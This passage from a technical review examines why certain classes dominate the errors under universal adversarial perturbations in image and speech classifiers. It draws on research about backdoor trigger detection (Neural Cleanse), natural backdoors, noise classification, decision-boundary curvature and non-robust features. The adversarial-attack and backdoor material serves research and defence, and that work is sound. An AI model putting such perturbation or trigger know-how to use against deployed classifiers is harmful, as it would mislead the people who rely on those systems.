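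1. For a given class, it searches for the smallest trigger that moves images into that class.
2. It repeats the search for every class.
3. It measures each trigger by the sum of its absolute changes and checks whether one class's trigger is far smaller than the median.

Because an unusually small trigger suggests a backdoor, an untampered network with a strongly dominant class could raise a false alarm. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can also find a trigger that works almost perfectly for a class nobody tampered with. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

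*Universal Soldier* (2023) trained a small network on handwritten digits with a backdoor for one class, then searched for a trigger for each class. For the classes without a backdoor, the search tended to find features unique to each digit. For the class with the backdoor, it found the planted pattern, which training had made stronger than the digit's own features. Adding that pattern became the easiest way to get an input assigned to the class. The researchers made the network sensitive to the pattern deliberately, whereas the speech study could only observe differences that had arisen in training.

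Networks can also acquire such patterns without tampering. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 models trained on clean data, including 20 ImageNet and 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers. It found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. These are fixed changes that send inputs to a chosen class much as a planted trigger would. On an ordinary VGG16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture, compared with 4.6% for a planted trigger tested in the same paper.

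Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to network design and training procedure. Their patch replaces pixels, while a universal perturbation adds a small change across the whole image, so a class that is an easy target for a patch may not be an easy target for a universal perturbation.

Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) measured distances between classes in MobileNet-V2, an ordinary ImageNet network, in *Label Universal Targeted Attack*. For each ordered pair of five classes, they searched for a single perturbation that moved 95% of the first class's training images into the second. They put no limit on the perturbation's length and averaged its final length over three runs. For each class, the table gives the average length for moving its images into the other four classes and the average for moving images from those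 four into it.

| Class | Average length to move its images out | Average length to move other images in |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 4,550 | 5,433 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,472 | 4,963 |
| Airship | 3,862 | 5,195 |
| School bus | 6,584 | 5,036 |
| Life boat | 5,319 | 5,158 |

The original class mattered far more than the target. Moving school buses out took 70% more than moving airships out, while the hardest target took only 9% more than the easiest. The averages for targets aren't quite comparable, because each leaves out the target's own images. Correcting for this makes "airship" the easiest target and "school bus" the hardest, about 11% apart. None of the five classes stands out as an especially easy target, but they are all vehicles, and a class that dominates as a target across ImageNet could easily be missing from such a small sample.

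Akhtar and colleagues suggest that airships occupy a compact region whose images move together, and that school buses occupy a flat, widespread one, but they didn't measure the regions' shapes. The lengths may not be the smallest possible, because each is the length at which a search reached its goal.

Their method works against dominance in one respect, because it is designed to move one class while leaving the predictions for all others unchanged. It only partly succeeded. In a separate test on four ImageNet networks, with pixel changes limited to 15, an average of 24% to 37% of images from the other classes also moved into the target. On a face-recognition network, only 1.9% did. Akhtar and colleagues think fewer moved because faces fill most of each picture, which leaves less irrelevant background to influence the perturbation.

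## Whether the dominant class has the largest decision region

A simple way to test Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conjecture about large regions is to pick inputs at random from the whole input space and see which class the network gives them most often. Vadillo and colleagues did this with their speech classifier. They drew 1,000,000 random sounds, choosing each of a sound's 16,000 values uniformly between −1 and 1, the full range a recording can take. The network labelled every one "silence".

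"Silence" had by far the largest decision region in this network, but it was not a dominant class. It received 0% of the errors, rounded to the nearest percentage point, in each of the 30 universal-attack runs, even when the attack could not use "left" or "unknown". If a million random inputs all belong to one class, the other eleven classes together very probably fill less than three millionths of the space. So "left" was dominant even though its region had almost no volume.

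A large region may instead make a class's own inputs less likely to change label. In the ten unrestricted runs, 11% to 18% of the "silence" recordings changed label, compared with 50% to 64% of the "go" recordings.

### Total size and nearness

The random sounds come from a narrow part of the space. Nearly all of them have a vector length of about 73, so they are loud hiss. The universal perturbations had a length of at most 0.1, so a perturbed recording stays very close to the original speech. The test measures the total size of each region but does not show which regions lie near speech.

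When inputs have thousands of values, the total volume of a class's decision region is a poor indicator of how close the region lies to natural inputs. Halving a circle's radius leaves a quarter of its area, but halving the radius of a ball in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images leaves about one part in 10^925 of its volume. If the smaller ball contained every natural image and its surroundings, a million random samples from the larger ball would almost certainly all fall outside it. A class can therefore occupy a negligible share of the space and still border almost every natural input.

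The region-size explanation still holds in a local form, in which the dominant class's region comes close to most natural inputs, whatever its total size. This version is compatible with the sensitivity explanation, because sensitivity can bring a region close. As in the three-class linear model, a class's region can be near an input because the class's score starts only slightly behind the leading score or because that class's score responds strongly to changes in the input.

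Random samples around each photograph would not measure nearness well either. Even random vectors as long as the universal perturbations changed few of CaffeNet's labels. Most of the space around a photograph belongs to the photograph's own class, and an attack has to find one of the few directions that lead out of that class's region.

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) examined the decision boundary near natural images in two CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary was flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few, many of which were shared across images. They then measured how much of a perturbation's length lay in the subspace spanned by 200 of these shared directions. For adversarial perturbations, this share was 64% in one network and 60% in the other, compared with 25% for random noise, which is about what chance would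 give.

Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether each class of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, forms a single connected region. They took pairs of points with the same label and searched for a path between them that stayed within the class. Each pair contained a photograph and either a second photograph, an adversarially perturbed photograph of something else, or a random image perturbed to get the same label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each kind and always found a path.

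This suggests that noise images and photographs that a network classifies as "bird" can lie in the same region. But that region may not be equally wide around both. A class could cover most of the noise while forming only a thin strip near photographs, or the reverse.

### What image networks call noise

In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) found that a ResNet-18 trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird", much like the speech result. The result held when Dai retrained the network from different starting weights and when he tried other designs, including VGG-16, which suggests that it comes from the training images rather than from chance in one training run. Dai suggested that bird images might spread over an unusually wide part of the image space, but when he grouped the original images by similarity, he found nothing special about birds.

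The favoured class depends on which other classes the network can choose. A network that Dai trained only on cats and dogs labelled all the noise "cat". It also labelled 93% of ships and 92% of airplanes "cat", but 73% of horses "dog". A network trained on airplanes and dogs labelled 99.7% of the noise "airplane".

Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million white-noise images to a small network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. It labelled most of them "8". They suggest this may be because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. They also used noise with faint structure, built from small striped patterns called Gabor wavelets. A network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, labelled 484,047 of a million such images "bag", 216,121 "pullover" and only three "sandal".

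Borji and Lin gave a million Gabor-noise images to seven pretrained ImageNet networks. GoogLeNet and SqueezeNet each put all the images in a single class, while ResNet-152 used 436 classes. The images were 32 by 32 pixels, but the networks were trained on 224 by 224 images, so the small size may have contributed to the concentration of predictions in few classes.

A network can also favour a class on noise without being confident in it. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) describes a test of Inception-v4, an ImageNet network, on 100 random-noise images. The network gave "kite" the highest average probability, at 8.4%, followed by "envelope" at 3.1%. An even spread would give each class 0.1%. The network was more confident on paintings by Jackson Pollock, which have more structure than noise. For seven of the eleven paintings, it gave a probability above 50% to a class such as "coil", "ant", "poncho"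 or "spider web".

The table compares these results with the earlier ones for universal perturbations. The ImageNet figures in the last column come from *FG-UAP*.

| Network | Type of noise | Main class for noise | Main class under universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech commands | uniform | silence, 100% | left or unknown in nine of ten runs |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | Gabor | one unnamed class, 100% | brain coral, 82% |
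| ResNet-152, ImageNet | Gabor | spread over 436 classes | theater curtain, 86% |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | random | kite, on average probability | not tested |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | random | bird, nearly all | not tested |
| Small network, handwritten digits | white | 8, most | not tested |
| Small network, Fashion-MNIST | Gabor | bag, 48% | not tested |

Only the speech network has a named class in both columns. For ResNet-152, we can still compare the number of classes, since the network assigned noise to hundreds of classes but 86% of perturbed photographs to one. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests with strong uniform noise, a network with the same architecture tended to classify images as "bottle", but their 16 categories did not include "theater curtain".

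CIFAR-10 allows a looser comparison. "Bird" absorbed the noise in Dai's networks, whereas "cat" received the largest share of errors under corruptions and individual attacks in the networks Medi and colleagues studied. The latter networks were adversarially trained, so the difference may come from the training rather than the type of input.

One training experiment suggests that the region occupied by noise matters little for ordinary pictures. *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces* (2018) added a separate class for random noise. This tended to raise accuracy on test pictures, especially when there were few training pictures, and the risk that the network would classify a real picture as noise vanished as the training set grew. The same change could be used to test the region-size explanation. If noise images were no longer classified as "bird" but most images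 under universal perturbations still were, the total volume of the "bird" region could not be the cause.

### Falling back on a constant guess

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why unfamiliar inputs so often get similar predictions. They compare a network's output with the best constant guess, the single prediction that minimizes average loss on the training data when the input is ignored. For an ordinary classifier, this guess assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

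Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes, household objects in other visual styles, skin images from other countries, blurred faces, and new kinds of animals and objects within known classes. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The unfamiliarity score was higher when the two were easier to tell apart.

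As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant guess. This happened in convolutional networks and transformers and with three different loss functions. The trend isn't universal, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it will occur.

Their explanation has two parts. The first is that the network's response to an unfamiliar input shrinks through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input features by a matrix of weights, and training shapes these weights around a small set of directions in which the features of familiar inputs lie. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie more outside those directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives a smaller result. In networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that the later layers' responses shrank as they rotated the digits or added noise to the CIFAR-10 images. An ImageNet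 network showed the same trend on sketches and renderings.

Second, the offsets mostly determine the output once the response is small. Kang and colleagues replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, which is like presenting a blank image inside the network. The output then depended only on the offsets in the remaining layers and closely matched the best constant guess.

In an invented example, three classes make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the training set, and the offsets equal the logarithms of these shares. A picture of the rarest class has features that add 5 to that class's score and nothing to the others. The table shows how the predicted label changes as the features shrink, with a balanced training set for comparison.

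| Feature size | Unbalanced: probability of the rare class | Unbalanced: label | Balanced: probability of the same class | Balanced: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 94% | rare class | 99% | same class |
| 50% | 58% | rare class | 86% | same class |
| 30% | 33% | most common class | 69% | same class |
| 0% | 10% | most common class | 33% | three-way tie |

When a classifier is trained on unbalanced data, shrinking features cause it to misclassify inputs as the most common class. No class should dominate when the training data is balanced, and the image keeps its label even as it becomes harder to recognise.

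A balanced network's offsets may not be exactly equal. If one of ten classes scores just 0.1 higher than the others once the features have vanished, its probability is only 10.9%, but the network predicts it every time. Kang and colleagues measured how close the probabilities came to the constant guess, not which class was most probable, so their results are compatible with the network assigning all noise inputs to one class.

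Their theory also suggests how unequal offsets could arise from balanced data. For a simplified network with two classes, they prove that the last offset depends only on the training examples with the smallest margin and favours the class that has more of them. A class with more difficult pictures can therefore end up with the higher offset.

Dai's results do not fit the simplest version of this explanation, which he considered: that noise leaves the features so weak that the class with the highest offset wins. "Bird" did not have the highest offset in the last layer, and the features' contribution to the scores was not small. However, Dai did not check the offsets in earlier layers. These also produce a constant signal, which reaches the last layer as part of its features, so a preference for "bird" could have come from there. It would help to set the features of a middle layer to zero,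 as Kang and colleagues did, and check whether "bird" still wins.

### Inputs that make the features grow

One of the two exceptions that Kang and colleagues report concerns adversarial inputs. They attacked handwritten digits with the fast gradient sign method, which Hirano and colleagues adapted to make universal perturbations of medical images. The attacked digits were more unfamiliar than ordinary test digits, yet the network's predictions for them were further from the constant guess. The attacked digits also produced larger features at every layer measured. The attack may push inputs towards patterns that match the network's weights, the opposite of what happens with most unfamiliar inputs.

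The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blur made its features smaller, but impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels, made them larger and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. Noise can therefore influence a prediction by resembling a feature the network has learned, not only by removing information.

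Recent theory helps explain why networks differ in how they behave outside their training range. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts the results of Kang and colleagues only for networks with bounded outputs, normalisation layers or high-dimensional inputs. Small networks that predict an unbounded number can behave differently. When one learned to square numbers between −3 and 3, its output kept growing roughly linearly far outside that range. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) finds that the outputs of very wide standard networks "explode" outside the training range, and that a single layer that rescales the features prevents this.

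A classifier's probabilities stay between zero and one even when its class scores grow without limit. As the scores keep growing, the weights eventually affect the prediction more than the offsets do, as happens far from the origin in the three-class linear model. If the features shrink instead, the offsets matter more. An unfamiliar input can either raise the scores or shrink the features, so its distance from the training pictures alone doesn't determine which class the classifier predicts.

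*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a stronger result for a type of model that classifies rows of a table. Under the paper's assumptions, the model gives exactly the same prediction for all sufficiently unfamiliar inputs. The proof relies on how such a model compares a new row with its training rows, so it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers.

### Noise and universal perturbations

Strong noise and universal perturbations can both outweigh the original image, but the same network can assign the resulting inputs to different classes. The speech classifier does this, and the shrinking and growing features in the digit network suggest why image classifiers might too. An attack searches for a pattern that the network responds to strongly. Random noise contains no pattern chosen to raise a class score, so its label can depend on offsets or accidental resemblances.

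Borji and Lin tested whether patterns found with noise also affect how a network labels real images. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that the network labelled as that digit, then mixed the average with new noise or with real digits. When the average made up 80% of the mixture, the network gave the average's label to 67% of the noise images but only 21% of the real digits, compared with 10% expected by chance. The averages therefore had some effect on real digits, but much less than on noise. Averaging also leaves a faint pattern, which a clearly drawn digit can easily outweigh.

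A related test on CIFAR-10 gives some support to a connection, although it did not use a universal perturbation. Borji and Lin averaged a network's internal responses to noise it had assigned to a given class, then added that average to its responses to real pictures. This easily moved pictures into "cat" or "bird" but less easily into "horse". The network may respond strongly to cat and bird patterns in both noise and photographs.

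The evidence favours two effects that can overlap. For speech, the difference between "silence" and "left" is clear. The evidence from images is weaker because the attack that enlarged the features was computed separately for each digit. Measuring feature size under a universal perturbation would be a more direct test. If the features grow while most images move into one class, shrinking features cannot explain the move.

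## Input directions tied to class identity

The third explanation for dominant classes is that the decision boundaries near many inputs share a few directions, and that these directions lead mainly into the dominant classes. Image studies give good evidence that such directions exist, but much less evidence that they favour particular classes.

### What the smallest perturbations have in common

The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the nearest decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed these perturbations for many ImageNet photographs on the network CaffeNet, scaled them to the same length, and used singular value decomposition to see how much they had in common.

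Singular value decomposition treats the perturbations as arrows and finds the line that best fits them all, then the best line at right angles to the first, and so on. Each line's direction is a singular vector, and its singular value measures how much of the arrows lies along it. For example, the arrows (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) each have length 1. Their squared horizontal parts add up to 2.84 and their squared vertical parts to 0.16. The singular values are the square roots of these sums, 1.69 and 0.40, so one direction describes the arrows fairly well. If the three arrows pointed 120 degrees apart, both singular values would be 1.22 and no direction would stand out.

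CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, unlike those of random vectors. Most of the smallest perturbations therefore lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixel values. To test whether this space matters, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors (all the vectors made by adding multiples of those 100) and added it to images they had not used in the decomposition. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole input space.

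The restriction helps because it concentrates a random vector's length in fewer directions. By a rough calculation, an unrestricted vector of length 2,000 in a space of about 150,000 pixel values typically moves an image only about 2,000/√150,000, or 5 units, along any given direction. A vector of the same length restricted to 100 directions typically moves it 2,000/√100, or 200 units, along each of them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to change a typical label, which implies that the nearest boundary is about 50 units away. The restricted vector can easily move the image that far, although often away from the boundary instead of towards it.

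Shared directions don't by themselves produce a dominant class. In a linear classifier with ten classes, every boundary is at right angles to the difference between two weight vectors, and these differences all fit into nine dimensions, however many pixels the images have, even if the classifier treats all ten classes alike. Singular value decomposition also counts a perturbation from "cat" to "dog" and its exact opposite as the same direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report only the fooling rate for their restricted vector, not which classes the images moved into.

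*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) also reports that adversarial perturbations occupy a few dominant directions, but it appears to apply the decomposition within each image. A direction is then a pattern of rows and columns in one image. Two perturbations could each have only a few dominant directions and share none of them, so the result isn't evidence about whether different images share directions.

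### Boundaries that bend around the image

Using the smallest perturbations to describe a decision boundary treats the boundary as flat. In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) examined how well this flat approximation explains universal perturbations. They proved that if the smallest perturbations for most images lie in an m-dimensional space, some vector changes most labels when either added or subtracted. Its length is at most proportional to √m times the distance to the boundary. In deep networks, however, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and this bound is too large to explain why universal perturbations can be so small.

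They found a better explanation in the curvature of the boundary. A boundary has positive curvature in a direction if it bends around the image, as the wall of a round room bends around someone inside, and negative curvature if it bends away.

Suppose an image is 1 unit from the nearest boundary, and a perturbation moves it at a right angle to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary is an arc of a circle of radius R that encloses the image, the image reaches it after √(2R − 1) units:

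| Shape of the boundary | Distance to the boundary at a right angle to the shortest path |
|---|---|
| Flat | never reached |
| Circle of radius 50 | 9.9 |
| Circle of radius 5 | 3.0 |
| Circle of radius 2 | 1.7 |

If the boundaries near most images bend this sharply in the same direction, one vector of the right length moves most images across their boundaries. The smallest perturbation that does this can still differ from image to image, because only the direction of bending has to be shared. The opposite vector works equally well in this example, since the circle bends the same way on both sides.

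To test the theory, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 images for LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and kept the directions in which it was most positive. The boundary also had positive curvature on average in these directions near 1,000 other images. Random vectors from the span of these directions changed nearly 85% of the labels. Random noise would need to be five times as long to change most labels. The vectors from the curved directions were about as effective as the group's original universal attack, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the span of the smallest perturbations did worse on the same network.

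The curved space contains many different universal perturbations, which may explain why an earlier attempt to train a network to resist them had limited success. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the network VGG-F further on perturbed images, the fooling rate of newly computed perturbations fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, then rose to 80.0% after a second round. They don't say whether the new perturbations sent images to the same classes as the old ones. If the new perturbations did, those classes' advantage couldn't depend on a single direction.

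Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of decision boundaries near 50 CIFAR-10 test images. Every boundary point had positive curvature in some directions and negative curvature in others. In ordinarily trained networks, the average over all directions tended to be negative, so the boundaries bent away from the images overall. A negative average is compatible with positive curvature in a few shared directions, because so few directions hardly affect an average over thousands.

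Paiton and colleagues also found a negative average when they looked only at directions that led to nearby boundaries. But they chose those directions separately for each image, so the result doesn't show how the boundaries bend in directions that many images share.

Adversarial training flattened the boundaries in their networks. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) likewise found much lower curvature in robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers than in standard ones. If shared curvature concentrates the errors, universal perturbations of a given size should produce weaker class dominance in adversarially trained networks.

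### Finding the directions for one class

The curvature averages from LeNet combine boundaries with whichever class happened to be nearest, so they don't link a direction to a class. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, adapted the method to examine one class at a time:

1. Choose a target class c, and take the images that the network assigns to other classes.
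2. Use DeepFool, this time aimed at c, to move each image approximately to the nearest point where c ties with the image's original class.
3. At that point, compute the second derivatives of the score of c minus the score of the original class. These measure how the slope of the score difference changes as the pixels change, and they form a square table called the Hessian, with one row and one column per pixel value.
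4. Average the Hessians over all the images.
5. Find the eigenvectors of the average. Each is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue λ is the average second derivative in that direction.

Suppose an image moves a distance s along one of these directions. The lead of class c over the original class is then approximately

lead at s = lead at the start + slope × s + ½λs².

If λ is positive, the last term favours c whether s is positive or negative. Moving an input along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue should therefore take it into c, and moving it along one with a large negative eigenvalue should take it out of c. Jetley and colleagues expected directions with λ close to zero to have little effect on whether the network predicts c.

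What the eigenvalues mean depends on how the Hessian is estimated and whether the network is smooth. The Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has more than nine million entries, so Jetley and colleagues didn't compute it in full. They estimated its effect on a given vector by comparing slopes at nearby points. Many of their networks consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, where the exact curvature is zero on the pieces and undefined at the edges. Comparing slopes a small distance apart smooths over the edges. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks with smooth activation functions.

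### How the class scores respond

Jetley and colleagues moved test images along the directions they had found and recorded the class scores. Their clearest example comes from Network in Network, trained on CIFAR-10. Adding or subtracting one direction, which looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, made the network classify images as "frog" largely regardless of what they showed. For example, it classified a deer with mild stripes as a frog. A second direction moved frogs into other classes.

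As the amount of the stripe pattern changed, the score for "frog" followed a curve of similar shape for most images, though the curve started higher for some than for others. The score is therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one that depends on the amount of the stripe pattern and one that depends on everything else in the image. In a linear classifier, the score is exactly such a sum. The stripes are a class-identity direction, a direction along which one class's score changes in much the same way for most images.

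In a linear classifier, if adding a vector to the input raises the score for "frog", subtracting it must lower the score. In these networks, the score tended to rise in both directions from some central point, so the vector's sign hardly mattered.

Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore sign because contrast can reverse in natural pictures. For example, a bird can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it. Handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset always have the same contrast, so a network trained on them need not learn to ignore sign, and the symmetry may not hold for that network.

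The pattern seen for frogs also held for randomly chosen target classes on four combinations of network and dataset. As the perturbation grew along the most positively curved direction, the target's median score overtook the highest competing score, and the networks classified more and more images from other classes as the target. Along the most negatively curved directions, they classified images of the target class as other classes. Along the flattest directions, the scores barely changed over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

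*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* provides related evidence that ImageNet networks have input directions that lead out of a class. Its perturbations for individual classes, computed from the network's weights without any training images, had fooling rates of 34% to 51%. These rates don't show which classes the networks assigned to the perturbed images.

### The same directions serve recognition and attack

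Jetley and colleagues tested whether a network uses these directions to recognise ordinary images or just responds strongly to them by accident. They kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen set of directions. They compared the most positively curved directions for each class, the most negatively curved, both together, and the flattest.

In many cases, relatively few curved directions were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy on both training and test images. Whether the curvature was positive or negative made little difference, but the flattest directions were much less useful. Jetley and colleagues conclude that networks learn to rely on the curved directions because they help classify new images, so these directions aren't a sign of overfitting.

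They then measured how much of different adversarial perturbations lay in the same sets of directions. Perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the original universal attack all had large components in the directions that preserved accuracy. When they restricted DeepFool to directions that contributed little to classification, it needed much larger perturbations.

Part of this overlap may come from the images. The directions in which DeepFool needed only small perturbations also contained more of the pictures' content. Removing the other directions leaves a picture that people can still recognise, so one would expect the network to recognise it too. The experiment shows that recognition and attack use the same directions, but it doesn't show that curvature alone determines which directions the network uses.

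If recognition and attack depend on the same directions, a defence that removes some of them should also reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an ImageNet network, by shrinking each image from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarging it again. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, and the fooling rate of DeepFool perturbations made for the original network fell from 100% to 41.65%. But making the perturbations ten times larger raised the fooling rate to 88.30%, even though their average length was only about 1.5% of an average image's.

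For ImageNet, Jetley and colleagues replaced the curvature method with singular value decomposition of DeepFool perturbations, which needed less computation and had given similar results on smaller images. These perturbations had no target class, so the resulting directions aren't tied to particular classes. The evidence linking curved directions to individual classes therefore comes from networks that classify small images, while most counts of dominant classes under universal perturbations come from ImageNet.

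### Whether some classes have stronger directions

Jetley and colleagues write that their results explain the dominant labels Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. In their view, these labels appear because particular input directions lead to particular classes.

Directions tied to a class explain why one perturbation can send very different images to the same class. They could also explain why a perturbation can have several dominant labels, as on GoogLeNet, since an attack could combine directions for more than one class. But they don't explain why one class dominates more often than another. Jetley and colleagues found directions leading into "frog" because they chose it as the target before running the algorithm, and they report that similar directions exist for all the other classes.

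If a network's class-identity directions were equally strong for every class, the attack would determine which class received the errors, as in the symmetric three-class model. So if these directions explain why "brain coral" attracts images under several attacks, the directions for "brain coral" should be stronger than those for most other classes.

One could test this by running the algorithm for every class and comparing the strength of each class's directions with the share of errors that class receives under untargeted universal attacks. The algorithm produces an eigenvalue for each direction, and Jetley and colleagues interpret its size as the class's sensitivity to that direction. They don't compare the eigenvalues across classes or relate them to which classes receive the errors.

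The comparison would need more than the eigenvalues. In the invented example below, each class starts behind the leading class by the same amount on every image, and the slope at the start is zero. A class takes the lead once ½λs² exceeds its starting deficit.

| Class | Starting deficit | Eigenvalue λ | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 8 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Rose | 8 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fern | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

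"Rose" and "fern" are equally easy to reach, so distance alone can't show whether a class is easy to reach because of a strong response or a small deficit. Similarly, distance in the linear model can't distinguish a longer weight vector from a larger offset.

The eigenvalues and deficits also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling all the class scores in a network would double every one of them without moving any boundary. Paiton and colleagues correct for this by dividing the second derivatives by the steepness of the score difference, which gives the curvature of the boundary itself. A comparison between classes would need a similar correction, because the scores for one class may be steeper than those for another.

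The slope of a classifier's scores might identify directions tied to class identity as well as their curvature does. Jetley and colleagues noticed that scores tended to be steep over a wide range around an image in the directions where they curved most near it. Slopes are easier to compute, so a researcher could more readily measure them for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

Data from Paiton and colleagues could help with part of this test. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found 50 directions at right angles to one another, starting with the one that led to the nearest boundary, and recorded which class lay across the boundary in each direction. For each original class, they used entropy to measure how varied these neighbouring classes were. In the ordinarily trained network, entropy was lowest for images of cars (1.01) and frogs (1.12) and highest for trucks (1.79). After adversarial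 training, it rose for every class except "bird" and "ship".

Entropy measures how many different classes tend to neighbour an image, but doesn't identify them. Two classes with the same low entropy could both be surrounded by "cat", or one by "truck" and the other by "deer". Counting how often each class appeared near images from all the other classes would show whether any one class lies close to most of the others. It wouldn't show whether the images share the directions that lead to that class, because Paiton and colleagues computed the directions separately for each image.

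### The singular vectors of the speech classifier

Vadillo and colleagues came closer to testing whether shared directions lead to dominant classes, using the twelve-class speech network in which "left" and "unknown" usually dominated. They computed a DeepFool perturbation for each of many recordings, found the singular vectors of these perturbations, and checked which classes the network assigned to recordings perturbed along each vector.

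The DeepFool perturbations showed no sign of shared directions in the raw sound. Their singular values fell about as slowly as those of random noise. In images, by contrast, the shared directions appear in the pixels themselves. One likely reason is that a pattern in sound can start at different moments. For example, a steady tone and the same tone shifted by a quarter of a cycle contain the same frequency, but as lists of values they are at right angles.

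Vadillo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the features that the network's fixed conversion step produces, a 99-by-40 table of frequencies over time. They subtracted each original recording's features from those of its perturbed version, then decomposed the differences. Here the singular values fell quickly.

They also fell quickly for random noise added to the raw sound and converted in the same way, so the conversion itself gives different perturbations something in common. A rapid fall in the singular values is therefore not enough to show that decision boundaries share directions. The effects on the labels are better evidence:

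| Test on the sound features, with vectors of length 100 | Singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations | Singular vectors of random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average fooling rate of random vectors from the span of the first 100 | about 48% | 17% |
| Share of the first 50 for which "left" and "unknown" received over half the errors | 84% | 32% |

The universal perturbations typically changed these features by a length of about 100. When Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the span of the first 500 singular vectors instead of the first 100, the fooling rate fell to about 18%. The first 50 or so singular vectors were the most effective, and a random vector from a larger span has less of its length in those directions.

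For 62% of the first 50 singular vectors, "left" and "unknown" together received more than 80% of the errors. The two classes received more than 70% of the errors for only 2% of the vectors derived from random noise. The directions that most DeepFool perturbations share thus lead mainly into the dominant classes, as the third explanation predicts.

For 16 of the 50 noise vectors, "left" and "unknown" together received more than half of the errors, compared with the roughly 18% they would receive if errors were spread evenly over the eleven wrong classes. The network seems somewhat biased towards these two classes even along directions that were not chosen to cross its decision boundaries.

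The main result can be explained without a difference in sensitivity. If "left" and "unknown" are the nearest wrong classes for most recordings, most of the DeepFool perturbations in the collection point towards them, and so will the leading singular vectors. Vadillo and colleagues' preprint doesn't report how many of the individual perturbations moved recordings into each class. The result therefore connects the classes close to individual recordings with those that dominate under a universal perturbation, but doesn't explain why those classes are close.

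The researchers could separate the two possibilities by aiming an equal number of perturbations at each class, so that "left" and "unknown" were no longer overrepresented. If the leading singular vectors still sent most recordings to those two classes, the model would have to be responding more strongly or consistently to their patterns, or giving them higher scores to begin with. Researchers could run the same test on an image classifier by perturbing the pixels directly.

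Vadillo and colleagues also leave the curvature of the speech network's boundaries to future work. The singular vectors of the smallest perturbations describe which way the boundaries face. The researchers added each singular vector to the features and also subtracted it, but their percentages don't show whether both changes led to the same class. If both did, the network would respond to sound patterns much as Network in Network responded to the frog stripes, and a linear account of its sensitivity would be incomplete.

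## Whether dominant classes are those with stronger non-robust features

A class might dominate because a network recognises it by patterns that a small perturbation can imitate. Vadillo and colleagues raised this possibility alongside their sensitivity hypothesis for speech but didn't test it. A test requires a measure of how informative and how fragile each class's patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) provides definitions for such a measure and reports experiments on images. Later researchers have examined the idea on images and artificial data but apparently not on sound.

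### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, two quantities describe a feature:

- Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x), which is positive if f tends to be high for one class and low for the other.
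- Its robust usefulness, as Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, calls it, is the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can take when an attacker may choose any permitted perturbation δ for each input.

A non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness, which means that an attacker can reverse its link to the label.

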